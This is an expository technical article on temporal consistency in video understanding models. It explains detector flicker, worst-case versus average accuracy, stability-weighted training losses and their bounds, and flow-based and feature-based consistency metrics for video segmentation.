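# Temporal consistency as a robustness property of video understanding models

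## How video models label frames, and what flicker is

A video is a sequence of still images, called frames. A video understanding model uses these frames to describe what is in the filmed scene, where each thing is, and which things are the same as in earlier frames. Cars, drones, robots and security systems run such models continuously. Temporal consistency means that the model's outputs change only as the scene changes. For example, while a parked car stays in plain view, the model should keep detecting it, labeling it as a car, and identifying it as the same car.

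A model's output flickers when it changes briefly with no matching change in the scene. Stanford DAWN's *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* gives an example from security-camera footage, where a standard detector's box around a car disappears and reappears between consecutive frames. Unsteady output can do harm. The software of the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had reclassified her several times in the seconds before the crash.

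### What the models put out

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel one class from a fixed list, such as road, car or pedestrian. A mask is the set of pixels that a model assigns to one class or object. Researchers usually score a mask by its intersection over union (IoU) with a mask drawn by a human annotator. IoU is the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together. If the model's mask of a dog and the annotator's mask each cover 100 pixels and have 80 in common, together they cover 120, and the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. The mIoU is the mean IoU over classes. A model with an IoU of 0.95 on road and 0.45 on pedestrians has an mIoU of 0.70 over those two classes.

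Object detection is coarser. A detector outputs a list of rectangles, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Neither output links one frame to the next. Multi-object tracking does this by giving each object an identity that it keeps across frames. For example, when a car enters the view, the model might give it the number 7 and attach that number to the car's box in each of the next 200 frames. Together, those boxes are the car's track. Tracking gets hard under occlusion, when one object hides another. If a cyclist rides behind a parked van and comes out 40 frames later, the tracker should give the cyclist the old number rather than assign a new one.

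In video object segmentation, someone marks an object in the first frame and the model outputs a mask of that object in every later frame. The object doesn't have to belong to a predefined class. Hong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Predicting Nothing Beats SAM 3*, point out that in realistic footage the object may leave the frame, become hidden, or reappear after a long interval, so the model has to output an accurate mask when the object is visible and an empty one when it is not.

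Other tasks combine these. The survey *Video Understanding* (2026) describes video instance segmentation as simultaneously detecting, segmenting and tracking every object of certain categories. Video panoptic segmentation also labels the background pixels.

### Frame-wise models and models that carry a state

The simplest way to process a video is to run an image model on each frame separately. This frame-wise model uses no information from earlier frames, so only the similarity between frames keeps its output steady. *Instant Video Models* (Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues, 2025) lists the practical reasons engineers choose this approach: image datasets are more varied and easier to get than video datasets, training on images takes far less computing power and memory, and progress on images often carries over to video.

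A stateful model carries information from one frame to the next. The version that needs the least computation adds a tracker after a frame-wise detector. A tracker of the widely used SORT type stores an estimate of each object's position, size and speed, predicts where its box should be in the next frame, and matches new detections to those predictions by overlap. Other methods predict masks for a whole sequence at once, which suits recorded video. A live camera needs an online method, which *VidEoMT* (2026) defines as one whose output at each moment depends only on the current frame and earlier ones.

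Current systems often mix the two designs. *SAM 3* (2026) presents a model that takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask and a unique identity for every matching object in the video. The model combines a detector that works on single images with a tracker that has a memory of past frames. Meta's later *SAM 3.1* tracks many objects jointly through a shared memory and runs about seven times faster with 128 objects.

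A tracker that keeps state between frames can still flicker, because the detector that feeds it may score each frame separately. Keeping state also allows a mistake in one frame to affect the next.

### How a small change in score deletes an object

A detector gives each box a continuous score, and software keeps only the boxes that score above a threshold. A small change in score can therefore make a detection appear or disappear. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a car scores 0.52, 0.48 and 0.53 in three successive frames. The score changes by at most 0.05 from one frame to the next, but the output includes the car in the first and third frames and omits it in the second.

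Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026) ran three modern detectors at this threshold in *Albireo* and call the effect detector flicker. The object remains visible, but partial occlusion, motion blur, or a change in lighting or scale pushes its score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would keep this car detected, but it would also let in more false boxes, and some other object's score would then hover around 0.45. Semantic segmentation has the same weakness at every pixel, because each pixel takes the class with the highest score. A slight disturbance is enough to flip a pixel that scores 0.49 for road and 0.48 for sidewalk.

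A tracker can make the gap longer. Many trackers delete an object when the detector misses it and, to guard against false detections, output a new one only after several matches. If a tracker requires three matches, the car above disappears for three frames instead of one. It is missing from the frame with the low score and from the next two, while the tracker waits for the third match.

Taherin and colleagues measured how much such gaps reduce detection accuracy on 200 dashcam clips. Their system runs the detector on about four frames in five and predicts the boxes in between. When the system also filled in missing boxes for up to two frames, average precision (a standard detection score, here counting a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5) rose from about 0.575 to 0.617. The detector alone, run on every frame, reached 0.609, so much of that gain recovers accuracy that the system had lost.

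### What moves the score

A very small change in an image can change the label a model gives it. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shifted photographs by one pixel and found that an image classifier's top prediction could change up to 30% of the time. That figure comes from shrunken photographs on a plain background. With ordinary crops, the rate was 5% to 14% for the three networks they compared most closely, which is still high for a change that no human viewer can detect.

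They identified subsampling as the cause. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors over the image, then discards most of the positions to save computation. If the network keeps every second position, a unit that responds only to a wheel exactly at its center will detect a wheel centered on an even pixel but miss one centered on an odd pixel. In InceptionResNetV2, a network of the time, the layers together keep one position in 60 along each axis, so the output is guaranteed to be exactly the same for only one shift in 3,600.

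Newer and much larger models do better but still have the problem. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) simulated a slight turn of the camera, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. DINOv2, a large vision model from Meta, kept its class label on 97.6% of random one-pixel shifts. If every frame of a 30-frames-per-second video behaved like a new random shift, which is only roughly true of a shaky camera, the label would change about once every second and a half. A stable label can also hide considerable changes in the model's internal representation. When Shifman and Weiss used that representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, the result stayed the same only 84.8% of the time.

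Careful design removes much of this instability. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) filters the signal inside a small vision transformer and raises the share of predictions that stay the same after a random whole-pixel shift from 83.7% to 99.2%, with no loss of accuracy. However, those shifts wrap around, so pixels that leave on the right come back on the left. Shifman and Weiss found that an earlier network with guaranteed stability under wrap-around shifts was still unstable under realistic ones.

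Noise, blur and compression do more damage, and they tend to vary from frame to frame even when the scene is still. Dutson and colleagues measured the share of pixels whose class changed between successive frames when a segmentation network, DeepLabv3+, processed street scenes from a computer game. The share was 7.9% on clean video, 21.6% under heavy JPEG compression and 31.2% with random black and white specks. Accuracy fell from 90% of pixels correct to about 30% under both corruptions, so they impaired recognition as well as consistency.

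The evidence on detectors is about missed objects rather than flicker. *OD-VIRAT* (2025) reports that severe noise or motion blur in surveillance footage cut the RetinaNet detector's accuracy to roughly a third. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) found that video compression lowered the number of objects detected, and that bicycles became nearly undetectable in low-quality H.265, a common video format. Such an object's score is near or below the threshold most of the time, and flicker is likely wherever stream quality varies.

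### Changes that belong to the scene and changes that do not

Objects do disappear from real scenes, and a consistent model's labels have to change when that happens. Almost every kind of error looks the same in the output as a correct response to a real change in the scene.

| Change in the output | Legitimate cause | Error |
|---|---|---|
| An object disappears or appears | It leaves or enters the view, something hides or uncovers it, or the film cuts to another shot | Flicker: the object is in plain view throughout, but its score dips below the threshold |
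| The class changes | The object really transforms, as when dough becomes bread | Class change without a cause: the label on an unchanged van goes from car to truck and back |
| A different identity appears in the same place | One person has left and another has taken the spot | Identity switch: two pedestrians cross, and each continues under the other's number |
| The mask moves or changes shape | The object or the camera moves | Drift: the mask slides gradually off a football player and onto a teammate |

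Drift mostly affects stateful models. If a model uses the mask from one frame to guide its search in the next, a mask that includes a few pixels of the teammate's shirt makes the next mask likely to include more of it.

In *Unsupervised Temporal Consistency Metric for Video Segmentation in Highly-Automated Driving*, Varghese, Bayzidi and colleagues give a rule of thumb for this distinction in driving: objects do not usually appear or disappear suddenly between consecutive frames unless something else hides or uncovers them. The rule requires a sufficiently high frame rate. A car at 50 km/h travels about half a meter between frames at 30 frames per second but nearly three meters at five, so at the lower rate a car that really did drive into view can seem to have appeared suddenly.

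Legitimate exceptions to the rule are more common in some footage than in others. Hong and colleagues counted the objects that are absent from at least one frame in the common test sets for video object segmentation. The share was 6.6% in DAVIS, from 2017, and 84.9% in SA-V, from 2025. A model that always marked an object as present would do well on the older videos but badly on the newer ones. Newer test sets also include cuts between shots and objects that change form.

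Camera motion makes errors harder to count, because a pixel that showed grass may now show a roof, and its label should change. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measures this effect in drone video. Between sampled frames, 30.25% of pixels changed label under the segmentation model SegEarth-OV. After the researchers used depth and camera position to line up the same points on the ground, 26.24% still changed label, so the drone's motion accounted for only about an eighth of the changes.

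### Why accuracy on single frames can miss the errors

The usual scores, such as mIoU, compare the prediction for each frame with that frame's correct answer and pool the results. Reordering the graded frames doesn't change the score, so the score can't measure how consistent the predictions are from one frame to the next. For example, suppose a pedestrian is in view for 100 frames. Detector A misses the pedestrian in frames 41 to 50, and detector B misses every tenth frame. Both are right in 90% of the frames, but at 30 frames per second detector A has a single gap of a third of a second, while detector B flickers ten times. A braking system that relied on these detectors would receive very different inputs from each.

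Errors on small objects also have little effect on pixel accuracy. A distant pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall fills about 0.2% of a 2,048-by-1,024 image, so if the model misses the pedestrian completely, pixel accuracy in that frame falls by at most 0.2 points. Identity switches have no effect on a score computed only from masks and classes, because two cars can swap identity numbers while every mask and class remains correct.

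Dutson and colleagues made DeepLabv3+'s labels more stable with almost no change in accuracy. They added small smoothing modules and left the model's original weights unchanged. On clean video, the share of pixels changing class per frame fell from 7.9% to 5.9%, a drop of about a quarter, while pixel accuracy went from 0.900 to 0.901.

Averaging scores over frames can rank a useless model first. Hong and colleagues built a test in which the target is visible in about a fifth of the frames, and scored it in the standard way, which gives an empty mask full marks whenever the target is absent. A program that outputs an empty mask for every frame scored 80.0, while SAM 3 scored 78.7. The program would also do best on a simple count of changes between frames, because its output never flickers.

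## Defining temporal consistency as a kind of robustness

Researchers usually define temporal consistency as a kind of robustness. A robust model keeps giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that shouldn't affect that answer. A low count of changes in the output isn't enough, because a program that outputs an empty mask for every frame never flickers. Researchers testing an image classifier for robustness have to change the input themselves, for example by adding noise to a photograph, but a video already contains such changes. Two neighboring frames of a parked car differ slightly in light, blur and camera position, while the right answer stays the same.

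### Averages over many videos

Dutson and colleagues define three quantities. Output stability is the negative of the total change between neighboring outputs:

$$S = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1} \delta\big(f(x_t),\, f(x_{t+1})\big)\right]$$

Here xₜ is frame number t, τ is the number of frames in the clip, and f(xₜ) is the output of model f for frame t. The distance between two outputs is δ, which for segmentation could be the share of pixels whose class differs. The sum runs over every pair of neighboring frames, and 𝔼 is the average over all clips in a dataset. The minus sign gives steadier models higher scores, up to a maximum of zero for an output that never changes. Longer clips have more pairs, so scores are comparable only between clips of similar length.

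This formula doesn't use ground-truth labels, so output stability can be computed on unannotated video. But a correct change in the output lowers the score as much as an incorrect one. When a car drives past the camera, for example, its mask should move in every frame, so a model that follows the car perfectly scores lower than one that labels the whole picture as road throughout.

Corruption robustness does include the correct answer:

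$$R_c = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \delta\big(f(\varepsilon_t(x_t)),\, y_t\big)\right]$$

The new symbols are yₜ, the correct output for frame t, and εₜ, a corruption of that frame, such as noise or snow. The corruption has a subscript because it can change from frame to frame, as falling snow does. The average now covers random corruptions as well as clips. Dutson and colleagues adapted this definition from one that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich proposed for image classifiers. Like mIoU, the adapted definition does not depend on the order of the frames.

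Corruption stability is output stability on corrupted frames:

$$S_c = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1} \delta\big(f(\varepsilon_t(x_t)),\, f(\varepsilon_{t+1}(x_{t+1}))\big)\right]$$

DeepLabv3+ scored poorly on both corruption stability and corruption robustness under heavy compression. The two scores often drop together, but they don't have to. If snow caused a model to label the entire street as sky in every frame, the model would have perfect corruption stability despite its terrible corruption robustness.

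Dutson and colleagues note that the last two formulas apply to a network's output and also to its intermediate features, the numbers it computes on the way to that output. None of the three formulas measures whether a model that carries a state from frame to frame recovers from a disturbance. The formulas also assume a frame-wise model, since f(xₜ) depends on a single frame. For a model with memory, the output at time t would also depend on earlier frames.

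Corruptions applied to single frames also don't disturb the order of frames. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested four video encoders, networks that turn a clip into a numerical summary, on 1,738 short clips of actions. Shuffling whole segments of a clip left accuracy moderate, but interleaving the frames destroyed it. Robustness to such changes may not always be desirable. A clip of someone opening a box shows someone closing it when played backward, so the label should change.

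### The worst nearby frame

An average can be high even if a model fails briefly in most videos. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, used a stricter definition, under which a prediction counts only if the model is right on every similar frame nearby:

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\, \max_{b \in B_i}\, L\big(f(b),\, y_i\big)$$

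For each of N videos, the researchers picked one frame at random as the anchor. Bᵢ is the set of frames near the anchor that look similar to it, and yᵢ is their correct label. L is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so one wrong frame makes the maximum of L over the set 1, and the whole set counts as a failure. If Bᵢ contained every image within a small numerical distance of the anchor, instead of real neighboring frames, this would be the usual definition of robustness to deliberate attacks.

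We can show how the definitions differ by using the earlier example of detectors A and B and the pedestrian who is in view for 100 frames, and adding a detector C that never finds the pedestrian. We assume that each frame serves as an anchor once, and that its similar frames are the ten before it and the ten after it.

| Detector | Frames right | Changes between neighboring frames | Worst-case accuracy |
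|---|---|---|---|
| A: one gap of ten frames | 90% | 2 | 70% |
| B: misses every tenth frame | 90% | 19 | 0% |
| C: never detects | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Plain accuracy is the same for A and B. The number of changes distinguishes them but ranks C first. Worst-case accuracy distinguishes A from B and correctly gives C a score of zero. B scores zero too, because every frame in the video is within ten frames of a miss.

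The comparison is fair only if the nearby frames show the same thing. Shankar and colleagues started with the ten frames on each side of each anchor, about a third of a second in either direction. Four annotators reviewed 71,660 pairs of frames and discarded those with significant motion, blur or background change, as well as those in which a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. The remaining 57,897 images, in 3,139 sets drawn from two existing video collections, became the test sets ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

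The researchers then compared accuracy on the anchors with worst-case accuracy for 45 image classifiers. The median drop was 16 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. For three object detectors, mean average precision fell by a median of 14 points. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the accuracy of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, fell from 67.5% on the anchors to 52.5% in the worst case. So for at least 22% of the anchors it classified correctly, it misclassified another frame within a third of a second.

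Real changes in the scene explain little of the drop. For the best classifier, it shrank only from 16.2 to 14.6 points after annotators removed dissimilar frames. The detectors also got worse at locating objects. When the researchers ignored the class and graded only the position of the box, scores still fell by 10.6 to 12.4 points.

Higher accuracy didn't necessarily make models more consistent. Further training on video frames raised the ResNet-50's anchor accuracy from 67.5% to 80.8%, but the drop in accuracy stayed at about 15 points.

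Much of the size of these drops comes from the strict definition. In concurrent work, Keren Gu and colleagues used a more lenient measure and found a loss of only about 3 points over the same time span. If a model were right on 95% of frames and its errors were independent, it would get 20 frames in a row right only 36% of the time. Worst-case accuracy is a good measure for a system that acts on every frame, such as an emergency brake, but average accuracy is closer to what users will notice in a program that labels holiday videos.

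The published version of the study, by Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues (2021) and under the same title, added CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from about 400 million captioned images. CLIP's accuracy fell by 6.1 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, from 95.3% to 89.2%, and by 6.7 points on YTBB-Robust. Part of the improvement seems to come from the fact that CLIP can choose directly among the test's own 30 classes, whereas a standard ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 finer ones. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, also reports that a classifier trained on ImageNet labels on top of CLIP's features lost 11.9 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, nearly twice as much. On YTBB-Robust, that classifier's anchor accuracy was 68.7%, far below the 95.2% CLIP reached by choosing among the test's classes, though its drop was slightly smaller.

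CLIP doesn't look robust under every definition. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) used ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which a photograph gradually changes, for example by getting brighter or tilting. It measured how often the model's top label changed within a sequence, whether or not the label was correct. A CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 113.7, against 53.0 for a standard ResNet-50. This CLIP model was smaller than the one in the video test and had to choose among 1,000 classes, so the two results are compatible. A claim that CLIP is more robust is therefore hard to interpret without the model size, the list of labels and the definition of robustness.

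All the models in the video test date from 2021 or earlier, so its results don't show how today's models would score. The test also covers only half of temporal consistency, which is whether a model's answer stays the same when it should. The annotators removed every pair of frames that differed much, so the right answer never changes within a set, and the test doesn't penalize a model for responding slowly to real changes.

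### How much weight stability can have

Training for output stability alone would produce a frozen output, because nothing scores higher. Dutson and colleagues therefore combine corruption stability with corruption robustness in one training loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$U_c = -(R_c + \lambda S_c)$$

The constant λ is the weight on stability. For a single clip, with ŷₜ as the model's output for frame t, the loss is

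$$u = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \delta(\hat{y}_t,\, y_t) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1} \delta(\hat{y}_t,\, \hat{y}_{t+1})$$

The first sum penalizes errors and the second penalizes changes. When λ is zero, only errors count. Once λ is large enough, ignoring the scene gives a lower total penalty than following it.

Three frames are enough to find the λ above which a frozen output has a lower loss than the correct one. Let the output be 1 if a pedestrian is in view and 0 if not, let δ be the absolute difference, and fix the first output at 0, which is correct. Suppose the pedestrian is visible only in the middle frame, so the truth is 0, 1, 0. The correct output makes no errors but changes twice, so its loss is 2λ. A frozen output of 0, 0, 0 makes one error and never changes, so its loss is 1. The frozen output therefore has the lower loss when λ is above 1/2.

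Now suppose the pedestrian appears and stays, so the truth is 0, 1, 1. The correct output changes once, so its penalty is λ. The frozen output is wrong on two frames, so its penalty is 2. Freezing has the lower penalty only when λ is above 2, which is the number of frames minus one.

Dutson and colleagues prove that both thresholds hold in general. They call λ < 1/2 the oracle bound, and when it holds, the correct output always has the lowest loss. If an output is wrong in some frame by a distance e, correcting that frame lowers the penalty for errors by e. The frame has at most two neighbors, and its distance from each can grow by at most e, so the penalty for changes rises by at most 2λe. When λ < 1/2, this rise is smaller than e, so the total loss falls and no wrong output can have the lowest loss.

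The collapse bound is λ > τ − 1. When this holds and the first output is fixed, repeating that output in every later frame gives the lowest loss, whatever happens in the scene. Suppose the output instead moves away from its starting value, reaching a maximum distance of e. This can reduce the error by at most e in each of the τ − 1 later frames, or (τ − 1)e in total. But covering that distance adds at least λe to the penalty for changes, which is more than the reduction in error, so moving increases the total loss.

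Between the two bounds, the result depends on how long an object stays in view. If a pedestrian appears for m frames in the middle of a clip and then leaves, the correct output receives a penalty of 2λ and the frozen one a penalty of m. With λ at 5, ignoring anyone in view for fewer than ten frames would give the lower penalty. Ten frames last a third of a second at 30 frames per second, and a child running out between parked cars might be visible for no longer than that.

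Both proofs assume that δ comes from a norm, a measure of the size of the difference between two outputs. Under a norm, a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and doubling a difference doubles its size. Absolute difference and straight-line distance qualify, but many common losses, such as squared error, don't. With the truth 0, 1, 0 and λ at only 0.2, the output with the lowest squared loss is roughly 0, 0.73, 0.12. This output understates the pedestrian in the middle frame and leaves a trace in the last. Dutson and colleagues say that such losses may still work in practice, but that λ may need more careful tuning.

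They also tested the collapse bound by training small smoothing modules on eight-frame clips, for which the bound is 7. One test was on enhancing images and the other on removing noise. With λ at 8, the output became practically constant in both. They recommend keeping λ below 0.5.

Keeping λ below 0.5 does not guarantee good results, because the oracle bound applies to a perfectly accurate model. Training can easily reach a frozen output but may be unable to reach a perfect one. Among imperfect outputs, the loss still favors steadier ones. If the truth is 0, 1, 0, the outputs 0, 0.5, 0 and 0, 1.5, 0 are equally far off, but with λ at 0.2 their losses are 0.7 and 1.1. Training will therefore tend to make the model understate changes rather than exaggerate them.

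Minimizing the gap between anchor accuracy and worst-case accuracy is an equally bad goal by itself. When Shankar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 directly on its worst nearby frames, the gap on ImageNet-Vid-Robust shrank from 15.1 points to 6.4, mostly because the model was wrong more often. Its anchor accuracy was only 36.2%, compared with 80.8% after ordinary training on video, and its worst-case accuracy was 29.8% instead of 65.7%.

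A high stability score can also come from too few observations. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* divides the scene below a drone into 20-centimeter cubes and calculates, for each cube, the share of the model's labels that agree with the most common one. The average score was 0.957, but the average cube was in view for only about 1.5 of the sampled frames. A cube with a single observation automatically scores a perfect 1, as does a cube that gets the same wrong label every time.

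### Smooth sequences and possible worlds

Definitions based on neighboring frames have another limit, which is that a sequence can go wrong without any sudden step. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, separate two properties for this reason. A video is temporally coherent if each pair of neighboring frames differs by no more than some tolerance, with a distance that penalizes implausible motion, changes of appearance and flicker. It is world-consistent if at least one possible course of events could have produced all of its frames:

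$$\exists\, w_{1:T} \in C,\ \pi_{1:T} \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{x}_t \in \operatorname{supp} O(\cdot \mid w_t, \pi_t) \ \text{ for all } t$$

In this formula, w₁ to w_T is a history of the world, with one state for each of the T frames, and π is the position and setting of the camera. C is the set of histories that obey the rules, for example that objects keep their identity and that unsupported things fall. O describes how a camera turns a state into a picture. The condition after "such that" means the camera could have recorded frame x̂ₜ when the world was in state wₜ.

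Smoothness between frames does not imply consistency across a whole video, or vice versa. In a generated tour of a house, the camera might leave the kitchen, go down the hall and return to show the sink on the opposite wall. Every step is smooth, but no real house fits the whole video. A cut from the kitchen to the garden changes the picture completely between two frames but shows nothing impossible.

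Cuts are a problem for any measure that relies on smoothness. *World Consistency Score* (2025) proposes a flicker penalty for generated video, which measures the difference between each frame and a prediction made by moving the previous frame's pixels along their estimated motion. The paper assumes a continuous scene and acknowledges that the penalty might otherwise treat cuts as flicker. Output stability has the same problem, since nearly every pixel's label may correctly change at a cut.

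Wu and colleagues define both properties for video that a model generates or predicts. Recorded footage is always world-consistent because real events produced it, so their definition doesn't directly apply to a model that labels such footage. One could extend it by treating the labels as a description of a scene and checking whether any possible scene fits. Labels that change from car to truck and back for the same vehicle would fail this check. But a model that calls a dog a wolf throughout the video would pass despite being wrong, because its labels describe a possible scene. For models that interpret video, Wu and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires accuracy about the actual scene and well-calibrated uncertainty about whatever is hidden or out of view.

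World consistency is also hard to measure because nobody can list every possible history, so Wu and colleagues call their definition a target for evaluation rather than a metric. Researchers instead test for particular violations, for example by hiding an object or returning the camera to an earlier place. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) evaluates 9,600 clips from world models, which predict how a scene will develop. It scores visual quality separately from whether the scene is still correct when the camera returns, so high visual quality can't make up for a misplaced object.

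Another approach is to change the starting conditions. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 video world models on pairs of nearly identical starting frames. In one example, a box rests a few millimeters before or past the edge of a table, which determines whether it falls. A good model should change its prediction when the box crosses that point and keep it the same when the box moves by the same amount elsewhere. All 11 models fell short, with predictions that flipped as often after changes that made no difference to the future as after changes that did. A model that predicted the same future from every starting frame would avoid needless flips, but it would also fail to change its prediction when the outcome changed.

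## Measuring agreement between neighbouring frames

The simplest measure of flicker is the label flip rate, the share of pixels whose class changes between two neighbouring frames. It requires no annotation, but it counts correct changes, such as those at the edges of a moving car. Most other measures are designed to separate these correct changes from the model's errors.

### Warping the earlier output

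Varghese and colleagues correct for motion with optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between two frames. Their metric, a warped mIoU, takes four steps:

1. Run the segmentation model on frames t−1 and t, which gives two maps of labels, yₜ₋₁ and yₜ.
2. Estimate the optical flow between the two images. This step doesn't use the labels.
3. Move each label in yₜ₋₁ along the flow and round to the nearest pixel. The result, ŷₜ, is the output we would expect for frame t from a consistent model.
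4. Compute the mIoU between ŷₜ and yₜ.

The score for a video of T frames is the average over all neighboring pairs:

$$\text{mTC} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \text{mIoU}(y_t,\, \hat{y}_t)$$

For example, suppose an object occupies pixels 1 to 4 of a row in one frame and pixels 2 to 5 in the next. The two masks share three pixels and together cover five, so without warping their IoU is 3/5, even though both are correct. Warping moves the first mask to pixels 2 to 5, and the IoU becomes 1.

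A score of 1 means only that the two outputs agree. A model that labels a van as a car in both frames still scores 1, as does a model whose mask is always a few pixels too wide.

### Results on driving video

Varghese and colleagues tested five segmentation networks on three unlabeled sequences from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and on 101 labeled frames from CamVid, a similar dataset. They also used optical flow to track points through the whole video and computed an older measure, the share of these tracks whose label never changes. All figures in the table are percentages.

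| Network | Warped mIoU, Cityscapes sequence 00 | Warped mIoU, CamVid | Point tracks with one label, CamVid | Accuracy (mIoU), CamVid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 72.72 | 70.53 | 85.81 | 57.13 |
| ERFNet | 67.52 | 87.96 | 69.96 | 80.06 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 72.67 | 80.56 | 82.19 | 56.98 |
| ResNet38-ASPP | 75.95 | 88.09 | 90.24 | 77.60 |
| HRNetv2 | 79.15 | 75.67 | 90.85 | 65.81 |

ERFNet has the lowest warped mIoU on the Cityscapes sequence but the second highest on CamVid, so a ranking from one video may not hold for another. The two consistency measures also disagree about the same outputs, since ERFNet ranks last on CamVid by point tracks. One possible reason is that a single flip anywhere in the video makes a point track inconsistent, but lowers the warped mIoU only for the pairs of frames it affects. The warped mIoU also gives every class equal weight, so a small class such as poles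 counts as much as road.

Varghese and colleagues argue that their metric can substitute for accuracy when no labels are available. They computed the correlation over time between warped mIoU and accuracy to see whether a network's accuracy falls in the same frames as its consistency. The correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.95 across the Cityscapes sequences.

Nobody had labeled the Cityscapes sequences by hand, so the researchers used HRNetv2's outputs as the correct answers. The Cityscapes correlations therefore show how well consistency tracks agreement with HRNetv2. If another network makes the same mistake as HRNetv2, the mistake counts as correct. HRNetv2's accuracy is 100% by construction, so this comparison can't show whether the network with the highest consistency score was also the most accurate.

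CamVid gives better evidence because its labels came from people. The correlations there ranged from 0.72 to 0.97, although the sequence lasts less than seven seconds. These correlations are also within each network. The relationship is weaker between networks. On CamVid, DeepLabv3+ had a higher warped mIoU than HRNetv2 but was nearly nine points less accurate.

### Flow errors and hidden pixels

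A warped score depends on the quality of the optical flow. If the flow is wrong by one pixel, the four-pixel row in the example goes back to an IoU of 3/5, while a row of 100 pixels still gets 99/101, or 0.98. Flow errors therefore lower the score most for classes made up of thin or small objects.

Varghese and colleagues repeated their calculation with four flow methods. ERFNet's score on CamVid ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 depending on the method, even though its outputs were the same. They conclude that the metric is fairly independent of the flow method, but this is truer of the rankings than of the values. The order of the five networks on CamVid stayed the same, apart from a tie for first place. On Cityscapes, three of the methods ranked HRNetv2 first, and the fourth ranked ResNet38-ASPP first. Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same flow method.

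The most accurate of the four methods took 3.7 seconds per pair of frames, and the fastest took 0.36 seconds. Varghese and colleagues suggest running the metric live in a car, but on their hardware even the fastest method processed fewer than three pairs per second.

Researchers can estimate how much error the flow adds by scoring labels that are already correct. In *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation*, Zhang, Borse and colleagues (2021) computed a flow-based score for human annotations of every frame. The annotations scored only 0.868 on DriveSeg, a driving video, and 0.945 on DAVIS, a collection of clips with one marked object each. A model that reproduced the human labels exactly would therefore appear to be 13% inconsistent on DriveSeg. Some of this may be real jitter in the annotations, but Zhang and colleagues attribute such underestimates to flow errors and occlusion.

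Occlusion leaves some pixels with no counterpart in the other frame. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the newly visible pixels were not in the earlier image, so no flow vector can lead to them. The usual remedy is to compute the flow in both directions. If following a pixel forward and then back doesn't end roughly where it started, the pixel was probably hidden in one of the frames, and the measure leaves it out. This makes the score fairer, but it also excludes the places where objects appear and disappear, where many models make mistakes.

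### Measures without optical flow

Zhang and colleagues propose a measure called perceptual consistency, which uses visual similarity instead of motion. An image network trained on a large general dataset turns each pixel of both frames into a list of numbers, or features, that describe its appearance and surroundings. For each pixel in the first frame, the method searches the second frame twice. The first search finds the most similar pixel of any label, with similarity c\*. The second finds the most similar pixel that the segmentation model gave the same label, with similarity c†.

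If the best match has the same label, the two similarities are equal and their ratio is 1. If the best match has a different label and a similarity of 0.9, and the best match with the same label has a similarity of 0.6, the ratio is about 0.67. The published formula first subtracts frame-wide averages from both similarities. It then averages the ratios over all pixels, does the same from the second frame to the first, and takes the lower of the two results.

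A pixel on a car's door can be matched to any similar pixel, not only to the same point on the door, so the method still finds a match when something hides the original point. On DriveSeg, the best match belonged to the same class 94.4% of the time, and at least one of the ten best matches belonged to it 98.9% of the time. Human annotations scored 0.985 on DriveSeg and 0.9985 on DAVIS, much closer to 1 than with the flow-based score.

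A measure that gave everything a high score would also score correct labels highly, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether perceptual consistency falls when frames are less consistent. In one test, they alternated a model's outputs with human labels and used the model's accuracy on each frame as the true consistency of the pair. With one network, perceptual consistency had a correlation of 0.743 with this reference, against 0.577 for the flow-based score. With another, the two were almost equal. This test mostly shows how well a measure tracks accuracy, so a second test is more convincing. It used KITTI, a driving dataset that comes with the true flow, and took the warped mIoU under that flow as the reference. Perceptual consistency was closer to it in five of six comparisons.

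Perceptual consistency still can't detect an error that is the same in both frames. If a model labels every pixel as road, the two searches return the same match and every ratio is 1. Zhang and colleagues suggest accounting for correctness by comparing an unlabeled frame with a nearby frame that people have labeled. They combined this comparison with the model's confidence to predict which pixels were wrong. With human labels for one frame in four, the chance of ranking a wrong pixel as more suspect than a right one rose from 0.897 to 0.938.

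An older alternative, introduced with DAVIS in 2016 for video object segmentation, compares the outlines of masks. As Varghese and colleagues describe it, the method traces the mask's outline in each frame and records the shape around each point on it. It then matches the points in one frame with those in the next so that the total difference in shape is as small as possible. A small total means that the shape changed smoothly.

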